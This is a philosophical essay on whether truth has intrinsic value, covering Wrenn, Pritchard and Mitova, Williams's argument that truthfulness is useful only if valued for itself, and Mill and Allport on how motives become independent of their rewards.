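| Value of a pointless truth | Refuses a ten-minute headache for any number of them | Refuses a very short headache for her first one | Prefers ignorance when the truth is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, and the same for each | A mistake if the number is large enough | A mistake if the headache is short enough | A mistake |
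| Smaller for each new one, with a low total | No mistake | A mistake if the headache is short enough | A mistake |
| Breaks ties only | No mistake | No mistake | A mistake |
| None | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |

Examples about headaches cannot settle which of the last two rows is right, because the rows differ only about truths we can have without giving anything up. Most people's intuitions favour the view that such truths have some value. Wrenn reports an example that Justin Fisher suggested to him. If neither option requires giving anything up, it seems a mistake to prefer a 99 per cent chance of a pointless truth to a 100 per cent chance. If pointless truths were worth nothing, it would not matter which option you took.

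So Wrenn's last step depends on explaining these intuitions away. He argues that we would have them even if truth had no intrinsic value, perhaps because we benefit from caring about truth or have come to associate it with success. Whether he is right makes little practical difference, because other things are almost never exactly equal, and a value that only breaks ties would hardly ever affect what anyone should do.

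### Belief's aim and the chess player

Wrenn's other explanation comes from the nature of belief. Someone who believes that it is raining on a dry day is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it, or supposes it for the sake of argument, is not. Many philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth. As Wrenn summarises them, David Velleman holds that aiming at truth is part of what makes a state a belief, while Nishi Shah disagrees but thinks that anyone who has the concept of belief understands belief as subject to the rule that one should believe only what is true.

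Wrenn compares believing with playing chess. To play chess, a person must be trying to checkmate her opponent's king. Checkmate has no intrinsic value, but it seems good in itself to anyone in the middle of a game, because playing consists in trying to achieve it. Similarly, truth would seem good in itself to anyone who thinks of herself as a believer, whether or not it is. The totally omniscient being would then seem better to us because it fully achieves what believers try to achieve.

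The comparison does better at explaining why error seems bad than why omniscience seems good. A woman who wins the only game of chess she ever plays has fully achieved the aim of chess, and that aim gives her no reason to play again. Likewise, someone with only a few beliefs, all of them true, has fully obeyed Shah's rule. To explain the appeal of omniscience, Wrenn has to assume that believers aim at a complete picture of the world as well as an accurate one. He does assume this, but it is a much stronger claim.

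Chess players can also stop playing and no longer care about checkmate, whereas people cannot stop having beliefs. If belief aims at truth, people will always have some tendency to treat truth as good in itself, although they may be content to have no belief on a particular subject. The filmgoer who did not want to know the ending could not help believing what her friend said, but she was not trying to acquire every true belief she could.

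Similarly, being good as a belief is different from being good without qualification. Pritchard defends the view that truth is the fundamental good from the intellectual point of view, but notes that it does not follow that truth is good without qualification. Checkmate is the best possible result from the point of view of chess, and it does not follow that checkmate is good without qualification either.

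### Which truths are worth wanting

Perhaps only some truths are worth having for their own sake, as Grimm thinks. He gives the example of wanting to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake. He wants to read it because it is funny and poignant, not because he values all reading, so he need not value reading the small print in a Sears catalogue. Similarly, someone can want a truth for its own sake because of its subject.

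Grimm suggests that people are naturally curious about two kinds of question. We wonder "What is he or she doing?" when a stranger in a coffee shop takes out a book, and we may wonder "Why are things this way rather than that?" when we see that the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. He thinks the first kind of curiosity comes mostly from practical concerns. Academics follow news of who is moving to which university, but few would follow the same news from a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri once the novelty had worn off. The question about the tides comes from puzzlement, which Grimm regards as the truly intellectual kind of curiosity.

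As Alston observed, people can ask why about almost anything, so they never run out of things to puzzle over. Grimm thinks this is why people suppose that curiosity extends to every truth. But interesting questions can be endless without including every question, just as the even numbers are endless but do not include 7.

Goldman and Alston accept a similar restriction. Goldman came to describe the central intellectual value as having the truth on topics of interest, and Alston wrote that the main function of cognition is to acquire true beliefs about matters that interest us. In *Why can't what is true be valuable?*, Hutchinson shows that truth could still explain why truths are valuable under such a restriction. He imagines that truths are valuable unless they have a rare disqualifying feature, "objective boringness". Being true would then explain why something is valuable, much as being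 a dog explains why an animal has four legs, although some dogs have three.

Grimm points out a problem with the restriction. We criticise careless beliefs even about specks of dust, so our standards for belief cannot all come from the value of the truths they help us reach. Bjelde (2020), in *Anything but the truth*, goes further and argues that treating truth as a value is never the best way to explain how we assess a belief as a belief. This weakens one argument for the intrinsic value of truth, that our intellectual standards would make no sense without it.

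Pritchard (2021), in *Veritic Desire*, tries to explain the preference for important truths without adding a second value. He thinks intellectual virtue, the admirable character of a good inquirer, includes a love of truth for its own sake. Suppose one door hides a deep truth about the universe and another hides the number of blades of grass on a lawn. A good inquirer would choose the deep truth even if it were useless, and Pritchard thinks she would do so because she loves truth.

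Her goal therefore cannot be to have as many true beliefs as possible, since she could achieve that more easily by memorising café menus than by doing science. Pritchard also doubts that anyone could count true beliefs, since a person who looks at a café sign might have one belief about it or separate beliefs about its colour, shape and distance. Adding up truths may have a deeper problem. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against basing what we ought to believe on the value of having true beliefs, and compares this approach with moral theories that put the good before the right and so often permit implausible trade-offs.

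In Pritchard's view, an untrained love of truth may treat all truths alike, but a mature one is a desire to understand the fundamental nature of reality. Understanding requires seeing how truths fit together, so a person can know a claim in theoretical physics because an expert told her it is true and still not understand it. Pritchard's example of someone who lacks this understanding is the hero of *The Truman Show*, who lives on a television set without realising it. Most of his everyday beliefs are true, including those about what he is doing today and the capital of France. But his wife and friends are actors, and he is wrong about the basic facts of his life.

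The example shows that the number of someone's true beliefs is a poor measure of how well she grasps the world. It is less clear that a belief's importance comes from truth alone. Pritchard compares the inquirer to a mapmaker, who must get the main features right before the small details. He says that a desire for accuracy already includes a desire to get the fundamentals right. But a plan of one garden can be perfectly accurate without showing the nearest mountain range. The mapmaker leaves the garden out because of what she wants the map to show, and the inquirer's preference for deep truths may also reflect something she wants besides truth.

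Many people would think something was wrong with a physicist who would not endure a ten-minute headache to learn how the universe began. If they are right, understanding may have intrinsic value even if a billion facts about grass do not. Wrenn could reply that the physicist would be giving up a great satisfaction, or that the value belongs to understanding rather than to truth. His conclusion about truth alone would then survive, but it would no longer count against the intrinsic value of most of what inquirers care about.

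### Value that comes from inquiry

Truth might also get its value from the search for it. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) describes a common idea that the goals of inquiry determine what is valuable from the intellectual point of view. But as the chess example shows, this does not establish that achieving those goals is worthwhile. In *A new argument for the non-instrumental value of truth*, Mitova (2023) gives a reason to think it is, arguing that inquiry is valuable for more than its results and that truth inherits some of its value from inquiry. In Korsgaard's terms, truth would then be finally but extrinsically valuable, that is, good for its own sake but because of something other than itself.

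Mitova claims that some goals get their value from the pursuit, whereas we usually suppose that a pursuit gets its value from its goal, as a search for a cure does. Mountaineering may be an example. The top of a mountain is just a patch of rock and snow, and reaching it matters because climbing is worth doing. If chess is worth playing for its own sake, even checkmate might be good for its own sake in this way.

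Mitova appeals to epistemic injustice to support the value of inquiry. Epistemic injustice is the wrong done to people as knowers, for example when listeners dismiss a witness out of prejudice. One way to connect the two is to imagine a woman whose colleagues ignore her questions because of her accent. She seems to be wronged even if the answers would have been of no practical use to her, and this would be easier to explain if taking part in inquiry were valuable in itself.

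A critic might object that inquiry matters because truth does, not the other way round as Mitova argues. Climbers could agree to race to a different rock, but an inquiry that stopped aiming at truth would no longer be inquiry. This shows that inquiry and truth are inseparable, but not which gives the other its value. Even if Mitova is right, her argument gives less reason to value a truth that no worthwhile inquiry would pursue, such as the number of blades of grass in Wrenn's yard.

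### Caring about truth that has no intrinsic value

Wrenn does not conclude that people should care less about truth for its own sake. He would also need the premise that nobody should care about a thing for its own sake unless it has intrinsic value, which he is reluctant to accept. His reluctance seems right, since few people would say that the child in Langton's example should stop loving the teddy bear.

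One reason to care about truth in this way is that it may benefit the person who does. As Wrenn describes it, the attitude includes some pure curiosity and some vigilance against even harmless errors. Curious people enjoy finding things out, and research begun with no practical purpose sometimes leads to useful discoveries. Wrenn also cites psychological research that links intellectual virtues with greater satisfaction in life, although this link alone does not show that the virtues cause the satisfaction.

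An attitude can be beneficial without being fitting. A patient may recover faster because she admires her doctor, but her admiration is fitting only if the doctor is admirable. Someone who accepts Wrenn's conclusion may still think concern for truth is fitting, perhaps because inquiry gives truth a value it would not have on its own, or because a person with beliefs cannot be wholly indifferent to whether they are true. These reasons are more controversial than the benefits of caring about truth, and they may not apply to every pointless truth.

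The warehouse clerk's *v* could therefore be 3 even if truth has no intrinsic value, and she would still tell the stranger on the train that she has not read his novel.

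## Williams's argument that truthfulness is useful only if valued for itself

Wrenn's practical case for caring about truth rests mainly on benefits to the person who cares, while Williams's case in *Truth and truthfulness* rests on benefits to everybody else. Sincere statements mainly help the listener, so Williams argued that a community gets the benefits of truthfulness only if its members value it for its own sake. His argument responds to a puzzle from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche and a challenge from the American philosopher Richard Rorty.

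### Nietzsche's puzzle

Nietzsche stated the puzzle in section 344, which he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887. He observed that scientists treat their convictions as hypotheses they must be ready to give up, but exempt the conviction that nothing is more necessary than truth and that everything else has only secondary value. He called this attitude the will to truth. Jenkins (2012) notes in *Nietzsche's Questions Concerning the Will to Truth* that it is central to Nietzsche's later philosophy.

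Nietzsche argues that the scientist's belief that truth is worth having at any price cannot have come from a "utilitarian calculation" (in the translation on Project Gutenberg). The obvious explanation for the belief is prudence, since being deceived is dangerous and people try to avoid it. But he objects that nobody knows enough about the world in advance to say whether complete distrust is safer than complete trust. Truth and untruth both keep proving useful, so someone who calculated the benefits would want truth most of the time and make exceptions, perhaps for the climber who gets further by overrating herself.

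Nietzsche concludes that the will to truth means "I will not deceive, not even myself", which is a moral commitment. He traces it to the belief, shared by Plato and Christianity, that God is truth. He thinks even scientists who reject religion still owe their zeal for truth to that belief.

If so, the will to truth may destroy its own support. In section 357 Nietzsche describes how the Christian conscience, made strict by confession, turned into the scientific conscience, which ruled out belief in God. On Queloz's reading, Nietzsche thought the unconditional will to truth was bound to erode its own basis, but not that people should give up truthfulness altogether.

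Nietzsche's argument shows that an individual could not reach an unconditional concern for truth by adding up its benefits to her. But benefits could still help explain the concern. A group might do better if its members did not calculate what each of them gains from truthfulness, and the group's needs could then help explain why they don't.

### Rorty's question

Rorty asked, in Queloz's wording, why we should value the truth at all, and concluded that we would be better off dropping the notion. In his 2002 review of Williams's book in the London Review of Books, he explains that pragmatists like him see no practical difference between trying to reach agreement with others and trying to find the truth, so they see no point in treating truth as a separate aim.

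Williams replied that brainwashing also produces agreement. He said that a justified belief is one supported by reasons to think it true, and that the pragmatist needs some other way to tell good methods from brainwashing. Rorty answered that we judge methods by arguing about them. People once thought Scripture was a good way to settle questions in astronomy, and they gave up that view after arguing about it. He doubted that philosophers could stand outside such arguments and certify the winning method as the one that leads to truth.

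Williams's main response to Rorty does not depend on a theory of truth. According to Queloz, he thought that nobody can do without the concept of truth, because we need it to understand anything as a belief or a statement. But people can stop caring about the truth on particular subjects, such as the distant past, where concern for the truth began at a certain time and could end. In his London Review of Books essay, Williams described a culture anxious not to be fooled yet suspicious of the idea of truth. He wanted to show what such a culture would lose if it stopped caring about the truth.

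### The pool of information

Williams begins with a small imaginary society, which he calls the State of Nature. Its members share a language but have no writing or elaborate technology. He did not intend it to describe early humans, and he said it did not even have to be possible. Like a scientific model, Queloz says, it leaves out most features of real societies so that we can see what truthfulness does for people.

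The argument has six steps:

1. People need information about the risks and opportunities around them.
2. Nobody can be everywhere at once, so they do better if they pool what they know. A woman who has just come down from the hills can tell the others about the bears there, and someone else can tell her about the river.
3. The pool is useful only if contributors take care to get things right and say what they believe, so it needs both Accuracy and Sincerity.
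4. The benefits of these dispositions go largely to other people, especially the benefits of Sincerity.
5. Someone who contributes only for her own benefit will therefore free ride. She will use what others tell her, and lie or skimp on checking when that suits her.
6. So the practice is stable only if people regard Accuracy and Sincerity as worth having for their own sake.

In step 3, Sincerity has to rule out more than literal lies. Williams discusses the story of Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and they did not realise who he was. His words were true, but listeners rely on more than the literal meaning of what they hear. Williams sees no great moral difference between misleading people like this and lying to them. But he thinks some questioners, such as a torturer or a murderous maniac, have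 no right to the truth. So the attitude he defends allows exceptions, unlike the scientist's devotion to truth at any price that puzzled Nietzsche.

Step 6 departs from ordinary reasoning about means and ends. Each villager, thinking only of her own interests, would like the others to value truth for its own sake while she remained free to lie. Queloz therefore says that an individual who reasons only about means cannot reach the result. Seeing that the group needs people who value truthfulness for itself would not make a villager one of them.

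### When a lie pays

Some invented numbers make the free-rider problem in step 5 precise. Suppose a villager who has found berries can gain 5 by sending the others the wrong way. If they find out that she lied, she keeps the 5 but suffers a penalty of 20. With a chance *p* of detection, the expected penalty is 20*p*. An agent with a purely instrumental concern for truth therefore lies when

5 > 20*p*,

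which means whenever detection is less likely than 25 per cent. An agent who also gives truth itself a weight of 3 (*v* = 3 in the earlier model) lies only when

5 > 3 + 20*p*,

which means below 10 per cent.

The difference can determine whether the pool survives. Suppose every report offers the same temptation and the chance of detection varies evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Then 25 per cent of reports will be lies in a village of instrumental agents, but only 10 per cent in a village where everyone has *v* = 3. Suppose also that following a true report gains a listener 10, while following a false one loses her 40. In the instrumental village, she can expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 from following a report, so she should ignore what people tell her. In the other village she can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so she should listen.

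Once nobody listens, lying no longer benefits the liar either. The villagers who value truthfulness only as a means may all foresee this, but a single lie has little effect on whether people trust reports in general, so none of them has enough reason to stop lying.

They might try harsher penalties. The table shows how likely detection must be to prevent a lie that gains 5.

| Weight given to truth (*v*) | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 100 |
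|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | Never lies | Never lies | Never lies |

A penalty of 50 makes instrumental agents as reliable as agents with *v* = 3 are under a penalty of 20, so punishment can partly replace intrinsic concern. But when there is no chance of detection, no penalty will deter an instrumental agent, and only someone whose *v* is above 5 will refuse to lie. Punishment also depends on villagers who investigate suspected lies and report honestly. Their work mostly benefits others, so they too have an incentive to free ride.

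On these numbers, step 6 also seems too strong if it means that everyone must value truthfulness for itself. Listeners are better off following reports as long as fewer than 20 per cent are false. In a mixed village, up to two-thirds of the members could be instrumental agents before the share of lies reached that level, provided the rest had *v* = 3. The pool needs enough people with an intrinsic concern for truth, and how many depends on the temptations, the penalties and the damage that lies do.

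### What makes truthfulness an intrinsic good

Williams went further and claimed that truthfulness really is an intrinsic good. He thought that two conditions are together enough to make something one:

- It is necessary, or nearly necessary, for basic human purposes and needs that people treat it as an intrinsic good.
- They can coherently treat it as one.

The argument about the pool is meant to establish the first condition. The second requires people to make sense of the value "from the inside", by connecting it with their emotions and other things they value. People can't come to value something for itself just by seeing that it would be useful to do so. According to Queloz, the ancient Greeks connected truthfulness with honour and shame, and later societies with freedom, equality and self-respect.

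In a passage McGinn quotes in The New York Review of Books, Williams describes what it is like to discover a lie. The listener thought he was learning how the world is, but finds that the picture he accepted was only a product of the speaker's will. He feels humiliated as well as disappointed, because the liar has exercised power over him. A person who resents such treatment, and would be ashamed to inflict it, can understand through these emotions why truthfulness matters, without referring to the pool of shared information.

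This is an unusual conception of intrinsic goodness. The British philosopher G. E. Moore had tested whether something was intrinsically good by asking whether its existence would still be good if nothing else existed, but Williams's second condition requires an intrinsic good to be connected with other values. Williams also rejected the idea that an intrinsic good must explain its own goodness. He proposed to explain what an intrinsic good is by starting from the fact that people value something as one, much as we explain what an end is by starting from the fact that people pursue it.

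So Williams and Wrenn are answering different questions. Wrenn asked whether a true belief is worth something regardless of anyone's attitude to it. Meeting Williams's conditions would show that people need to value truthfulness for itself and can do so without confusion, but not that knowing the number of blades of grass on a lawn is worth a headache. Williams denied that "really" being an intrinsic good could mean anything more than meeting those conditions.

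Rorty objected that the conditions are useless unless we can tell when people are treating something as an intrinsic good. Most people, if asked why trustworthiness is good, would mention its benefits, perhaps saying that society would break down if everybody lied. Rorty wondered what behaviour could show that this was not their real reason. If someone who gives this reason also tells the truth to a stranger on a train, when she knows that one lie would harm nobody, she is probably not acting on it. As in the warehouse clerk's case, this evidence is not proof, but it partly answers Rorty's question.

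The conditions might also seem too permissive. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer worries that deception can be defended as useful too. In the *Republic*, Plato recommended a founding myth that would benefit the city if its citizens believed it. If a city could not survive unless its people treated such a myth as sacred, the myth might satisfy the first condition. It would be less likely to satisfy the second, because citizens who learned why the city taught them the myth would also learn that it was false. By contrast, someone could learn why her village needs truthful people without discovering that she had believed anything false.

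### McGinn's objections

McGinn accepts that people value truthfulness for itself but denies that Williams's story supports their doing so. Queloz divides his criticism into three objections.

The first objection is that showing what a virtue is good for can show only its instrumental value. The Notre Dame reviewer agrees that the story proves only that truthfulness is useful. Queloz replies that people already treat truthfulness as an intrinsic good, and that Williams was not trying to give it a value it lacked. The story shows that people need to treat it this way and can continue to do so once they understand why. This reply succeeds if Williams is right about what an intrinsic good is. A critic who thinks, like Wrenn, that goodness does not depend on what people need to value will still say that Williams has defended an attitude without showing that its object is good.

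McGinn's second objection is that the argument is a disguised form of utilitarianism, the theory that things are good so far as they increase well-being. The charge is awkward for Williams, a leading critic of that theory. He had attacked indirect utilitarianism, which says that people should often follow their moral feelings without calculating, since this produces the most well-being. An indirect utilitarian has to think of truthfulness as valuable in itself when she acts, but as only instrumentally valuable when she reflects. Williams thought that a person could not maintain both views, since she cannot keep her reflections from affecting her actions.

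Queloz answers by removing the word "only". People can think that something is both good in itself and useful without contradicting themselves. He also applies his distinction between a value that people hold and the good that holding it does them, and places the usefulness in their holding it. Williams also differs from the utilitarian, for whom the benefits ultimately justify being truthful. For Williams, they mainly explain why people have the value, and most of the justification comes from the value itself.

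This matters when a villager is tempted to tell a lie that she knows will do no harm. If she is an indirect utilitarian, she has to admit that her usual reason for honesty is missing. On Williams's view, she can know that her village benefits from people like her without treating that benefit as her reason, so she still has her reason to be honest when the benefit is absent. Her position is at least consistent, but whether people who learned to see their honesty this way would remain as honest as before is a psychological question that Queloz's distinctions do not settle.

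The third objection is that the story is redundant. McGinn asks why Williams does not drop the imaginary society and simply say that truthfulness increases well-being. He adds that explaining how stealing might arise does nothing to justify it. Queloz replies that explaining truthfulness directly by its usefulness would misdescribe real truthful people, most of whom are not thinking about the benefits. The model starts with villagers who have only instrumental motives and shows that their practice would fail, which explains why people's actual practice includes another kind of motive.

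McGinn is partly right, because the calculation about the berries shows why a pool of instrumental agents is unstable and needs no story about how truthfulness developed. But the calculation differs from the simple utilitarian argument McGinn would use instead of the story, because it concerns which motives people must have, not just whether telling the truth does good.

McGinn ends his criticism by asking, "What if the information did nobody any good at all?" Queloz accepts that Williams's model gives people no reason to prefer the truth about the distant past to a myth. Williams turned to history for such a reason. He credited the Greek historian Thucydides with insisting that claims about remote times are true or false in the same way as claims about recent ones. The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Herodotus had already done most of this. Williams also argued that liberal societies have a special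 reason to want truthful history, since their politics depends partly on fear of cruelty, and knowledge of past atrocities keeps that fear alive. So the reasons for truthfulness differ by subject, and the need to pool information is only the most widely shared of them.

### Self-effacing functionality

Queloz uses the term *self-effacing functionality* for a practice that is useful only because people do not engage in it for its usefulness. Such a practice has to meet four conditions:

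- **Functionality.** The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of the people who engage in it.
- **Autonomy.** Their motives do not depend on its being useful in any given case.
- **Dependence.** It would be unstable or ineffective if they engaged in it only when it was useful.
- **Explanatory connection.** They have these independent motives because the practice depends on them.

Many useful practices meet only the first two conditions. Queloz's example is eating sweet fruit. People eat it because they like it, and it is also good for them, but if they stopped liking it, they could still eat it for their health. Another example would be a village whose elders teach everyone to boil water as a religious rite. The villagers don't know that the rite prevents disease, but it would work just as well if they boiled the water for that reason.

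| Condition | Truthfulness in the pool | Eating sweet fruit | Boiling water as a rite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence | Yes: instrumental agents would free ride | No: concern for health would be enough | No: knowledge of the disease would be enough |
| Explanatory connection | Yes, if Williams is right | No | No |

Queloz quotes the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that this is a common feature of ethical norms, including promise-keeping, property rights and the rule of law. A promise is useful largely because the person who made it will keep it even when breaking it would be more convenient.

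The explanatory connection is the hardest condition to establish. A village may need people who value truth for itself and still not produce any. The explanation therefore needs a process that leads from the need to the motive. Parents might praise honest children because everyone depends on honest neighbours, or villages without honest people might break up. Williams's model shows why such a process would be useful, but not that it took place.

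Autonomy, however, requires less than an intrinsic concern for truth. The habitual agent in the earlier model meets the requirement, as does someone who refuses to lie because her father never lied, or because she believes that God is truth. A pool of such people could work very well. Williams's argument therefore most directly supports the claim that a community needs people whose truthfulness does not depend on its rewards, and intrinsic concern is one way to meet that need.

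Intrinsic concern for truth may keep people truthful for longer than some of the alternatives. Nietzsche's example shows how a concern for truth that depends on a religious belief can lead people to examine that belief and abandon it. Habit may keep people from lying, but it does less to make them investigate something new. Williams could add that a person's concern for truth need not come from ideas such as honour, which can help her understand why truth matters while she still values it for itself.

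### The function of a motive and its content

Queloz's replies depend on distinguishing the *content* of a motive, which is what the person wants, from its *function*, which is what having the motive does for her or for others. Queloz says that truthfulness is useful as a motive, but that its usefulness is not part of its content.

Parental love helps children survive, and this may be why human beings have it. But a father who sits up all night with a sick daughter wants her to get well, not to perform the function of parental love, and he would not love her less if he learned what that function was. In the same way, the woman who warns her neighbours about the bears may want only to tell them how things are. Her wanting this sustains the pool of shared information, whether or not she has ever thought about it.

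People can value truth for itself even if they came to value it because doing so was useful. The common inference that they really value only the usefulness confuses the explanation of why they have the motive with what they care about.

The distinction between content and function also resolves part of Nietzsche's puzzle. He was right that a scientist cannot arrive at her devotion to truth by calculating its benefits, but this is a point about the content of her devotion, and its function may still be to supply other people with reliable information. Williams's argument does not explain why anyone would put truth above everything else, because pooling information requires only a concern for truth strong enough to resist ordinary temptations, so Nietzsche could still say that the extreme form has religious roots.

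### The settled deceiver

Suppose a villager does not value truth, lies well and seldom gets caught. He may accept every step of Williams's argument and still have no reason to change. The argument shows that the village needs people who value truth for itself, but he cares only about his own interests, and the others' honesty serves those very well.

Someone might tell the deceiver that if everyone were like him, there would be no trust left to exploit. Queloz points out that this would move only someone who already cares about more than his own advantage. The deceiver can reply that not everyone is like him. If the other villagers have *v* = 3, listeners will do better to follow reports until habitual liars supply more than one report in nine. In a village of fifty where everyone reports equally often, one liar supplies only one report in fifty.

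This result fits Williams's general view that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from motives he already has. The deceiver could not reach honesty this way, and Williams did not think ethical arguments could convert such people. Queloz describes the argument as addressed to those who already value truthfulness and may be losing confidence in it. It can reassure them that their attitude is neither a superstition nor a mistake, and it gives the village a reason to teach its children honesty and to guard against liars.

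### A society that pays for truthfulness

Queloz also concedes that if a society systematically rewarded truthfulness with material benefits, those rewards could, in principle, do what intrinsic concern for truthfulness does in the State of Nature.

Suppose the instrumental villagers keep the penalty of 20 and also pay 30 for every report that they check and find to be true. The expected value of a truthful report is now 30*p*, and that of a lie is 5 − 20*p*. A villager with no concern for truth itself will therefore lie only when *p* is below 10 per cent. A villager with *v* = 3 behaves the same way without the payments, so the pool works equally well and listeners can trust what they hear. Truthfulness in this village would no longer meet the Dependence condition, because its usefulness would not depend on anyone's valuing it for itself.

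Williams's conclusion is therefore conditional. Communities need intrinsic concern for truth, or something that works like it, to the extent that they cannot check and reward enough of what people say. A village without writing can check very little. A richer society can check more, but not what someone saw when she was alone or how she feels. It would also have to pay people to do the checking and make sure that they tell the truth too.

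The two villages would look the same to a listener until the payments stopped. The villagers with *v* = 3 never received any, so their behaviour would not change. The others would go back to lying whenever the chance of detection was below 25 per cent, and their neighbours would again do better to ignore them.

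## How people come to tell the truth when nothing rewards it

Children soon learn that honest answers please their parents and lies anger them, so their first reasons for telling the truth are probably instrumental. If some of them grow up to be honest even with strangers on trains, they may have come to value truth as an end. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of how this happens, and economists have measured how often adults tell the truth when they could safely lie.

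### Mill on money and virtue

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), compares virtue with money. People at first want money only for what it will buy, but it helps them get so many things that they come to associate it with pleasure and desire it for itself. Mill observes that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while a person loses interest in everything money could buy. He thought virtue could follow the same course. People value it at first because it brings pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain, and eventually they love it for itself.

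Suppose a girl's parents praise her when she owns up to something and scold her when they catch her lying. On Mill's account, honesty gradually becomes pleasant to her and lying painful, even when her parents will never find out. She can then keep her motive to be honest after they stop praising her.

Mill also held that people desire only happiness. To reconcile this with the desire for other things for their own sake, he said that such things become part of a person's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replied that Mill's remarks about money and virtue were in "naked and glaring contradiction" with his argument that people desire only pleasure. A miser who wants coins for their own sake wants something that is not a pleasure. Moore seems right about this, but Mill's account of how such desires arise could be true even if his theory of happiness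 is false.

It is less clear that the girl's new motive is an intrinsic concern for truth. If she could take a pill that prevents guilt, it would give her no reason to lie if she cared about truth itself, but taking it and lying would suit her as well as telling the truth if she only wanted to avoid guilt. Mill says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because having it is pleasant to them or lacking it is painful, and this description fits her in either case. Association might therefore leave her with only a tendency to feel guilty whenever she lies. Without the pill, that tendency would make her behave just as if the weight she gave to truth (*v* in the earlier model) were above zero.

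Mill distinguished this new desire from a habit of will. A person first does the right thing because she desires it, but after enough repetition she can keep doing it without thinking of any pleasure, even when the pleasure has faded or the drawbacks have grown. Training by reward can therefore produce either someone who values truth for its own sake or someone who tells it out of habit. Mill relied more on habit because he thought feelings of pleasure and pain could not keep anyone reliably honest until habit supported them, although he denied that a habit was good in itself.

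In *What Utilitarianism Is*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Mill applied these ideas to truthfulness. A lie may get someone out of a momentary embarrassment, but Mill thought a sensitive feeling about truthfulness was one of the most useful things people could cultivate, because human happiness depends so heavily on trust. He allowed a few exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, but he wanted people to define the limits of these exceptions so that they would not spread.

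### Mill's breakdown

Mill's *Autobiography* (1873) describes how his father and teachers used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the good of mankind. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about at once. He realised he would not, and for months he felt no desire for the ends he had been brought up to serve.

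Mill explained that praise and blame create associations that are "artificial and casual". Nothing naturally connects a parent's praise with the thing the child is learning to love, and someone who analyses her own feelings will notice this. The habit of analysis then weakens the feeling, but it doesn't weaken her belief that one thing causes another, because that connection is real. Mill concluded that associations made by praise would last only if they had become practically unbreakable before the child learned to analyse them.

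If Mill was right, a person could lose her concern for truth without anyone withdrawing a reward, just by recognising that she hates lying because her parents scolded her for it. But truthfulness may be safer than Mill's youthful zeal for reform, because it has natural connections that a child can discover for herself, such as how it feels when a friend lies to her and what happens when she acts on a mistake. These experiences would still make sense to her after she understood her upbringing, which is close to what Williams meant by making sense of a value from the inside.

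Mill's story is weak evidence for his theory. He also lost his pleasure in his favourite books, which suggests that he was suffering from a general depression rather than from the analysis of one set of motives. Perhaps most tellingly, he kept working for at least one winter after his desires had gone, continuing his usual occupations "by the mere force of habit" and even writing speeches for his debating society.

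### Allport's workman

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He called this functional autonomy. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a wealthy banker, he still longs for the sea. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, although nobody will praise his careful work and it may lose him money.

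On this account, a person begins an activity for an ordinary reason such as pay or praise, and after long practice comes to want to do it for its own sake. Allport used "autonomy" to mean independence from the old reward, so the new motive should survive when that reward ends. The warehouse clerk might begin counting carefully to earn her bonus and later find a wrong total unbearable.

Allport offered a wide range of evidence:

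- Rats that would learn a task only when they were hungry often went on performing it after they had eaten their fill.
- Rats trained to take a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one.
- An experimenter put an irritating substance on rats' ears, and they were still cleaning their ears unusually often a month later, when a microscope showed no irritation.
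- Factory workers who had speeded up for a special incentive kept up the pace after their employers withdrew it.
- Students who took a subject because it was compulsory, or because the class met at a convenient hour, sometimes became absorbed in it for life.

Most of Allport's examples show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, which habit would explain equally well. The rats, for example, had presumably not come to value clean ears. Only the students clearly acquired a new interest, and many other students forget a compulsory subject as soon as the exam is over. Allport described a real kind of change but gave no way to predict who will undergo it.

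The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to views of this kind. If practising a skill creates a motive to use it, people should be most motivated by the skills they have practised most, but they don't go for walks because they are good at walking. Allport accepted the point and revised the theory, proposing that only unfinished skills and interests provide their own motive. People enjoy dressing themselves as children, when they are still learning how, but not as adults who mastered it long ago. Science, art and love remain motivating because nobody ever completes them.

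This revision has different implications for accuracy and sincerity, the two parts of truthfulness. There is always more to check, so on Allport's view accuracy could easily become a lasting interest. Saying what one believes is much easier to master, so sincerity might end up like dressing, something an honest person does automatically and without much desire to do it.

### Value autonomisation and evaluative conditioning

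The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson (2009) proposed a similar process, which they called *value autonomisation*. As Wrenn explains it, people first value a type of thing because it regularly leads to something else they value, then come to value it in its own right, even when it doesn't lead to that result. Good motives are an example. People presumably value the desire to help because it usually produces help, but they still think well of someone whose attempt fails.

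Goldman and Olsson used the idea to explain why people value knowledge more than lucky true belief. Wrenn extends it to true belief itself. People who act on true beliefs usually do better, so they may come to value all true beliefs, even trivial ones about grass. He stresses that the process changes only how people value things and cannot give truth a worth it lacked.

The new attitude should survive in any single case where truth brings no benefit. The proposal does not specify how independent the new value is, so it is harder to predict what would happen if true beliefs stopped being useful altogether. Regular usefulness also does not always lead to independent value. Aspirin regularly relieves headaches, but nobody thinks relief is better for having come from an aspirin. Without some account of why people treat motives differently from aspirin, we cannot predict whether they will treat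 truth like a motive or like aspirin.

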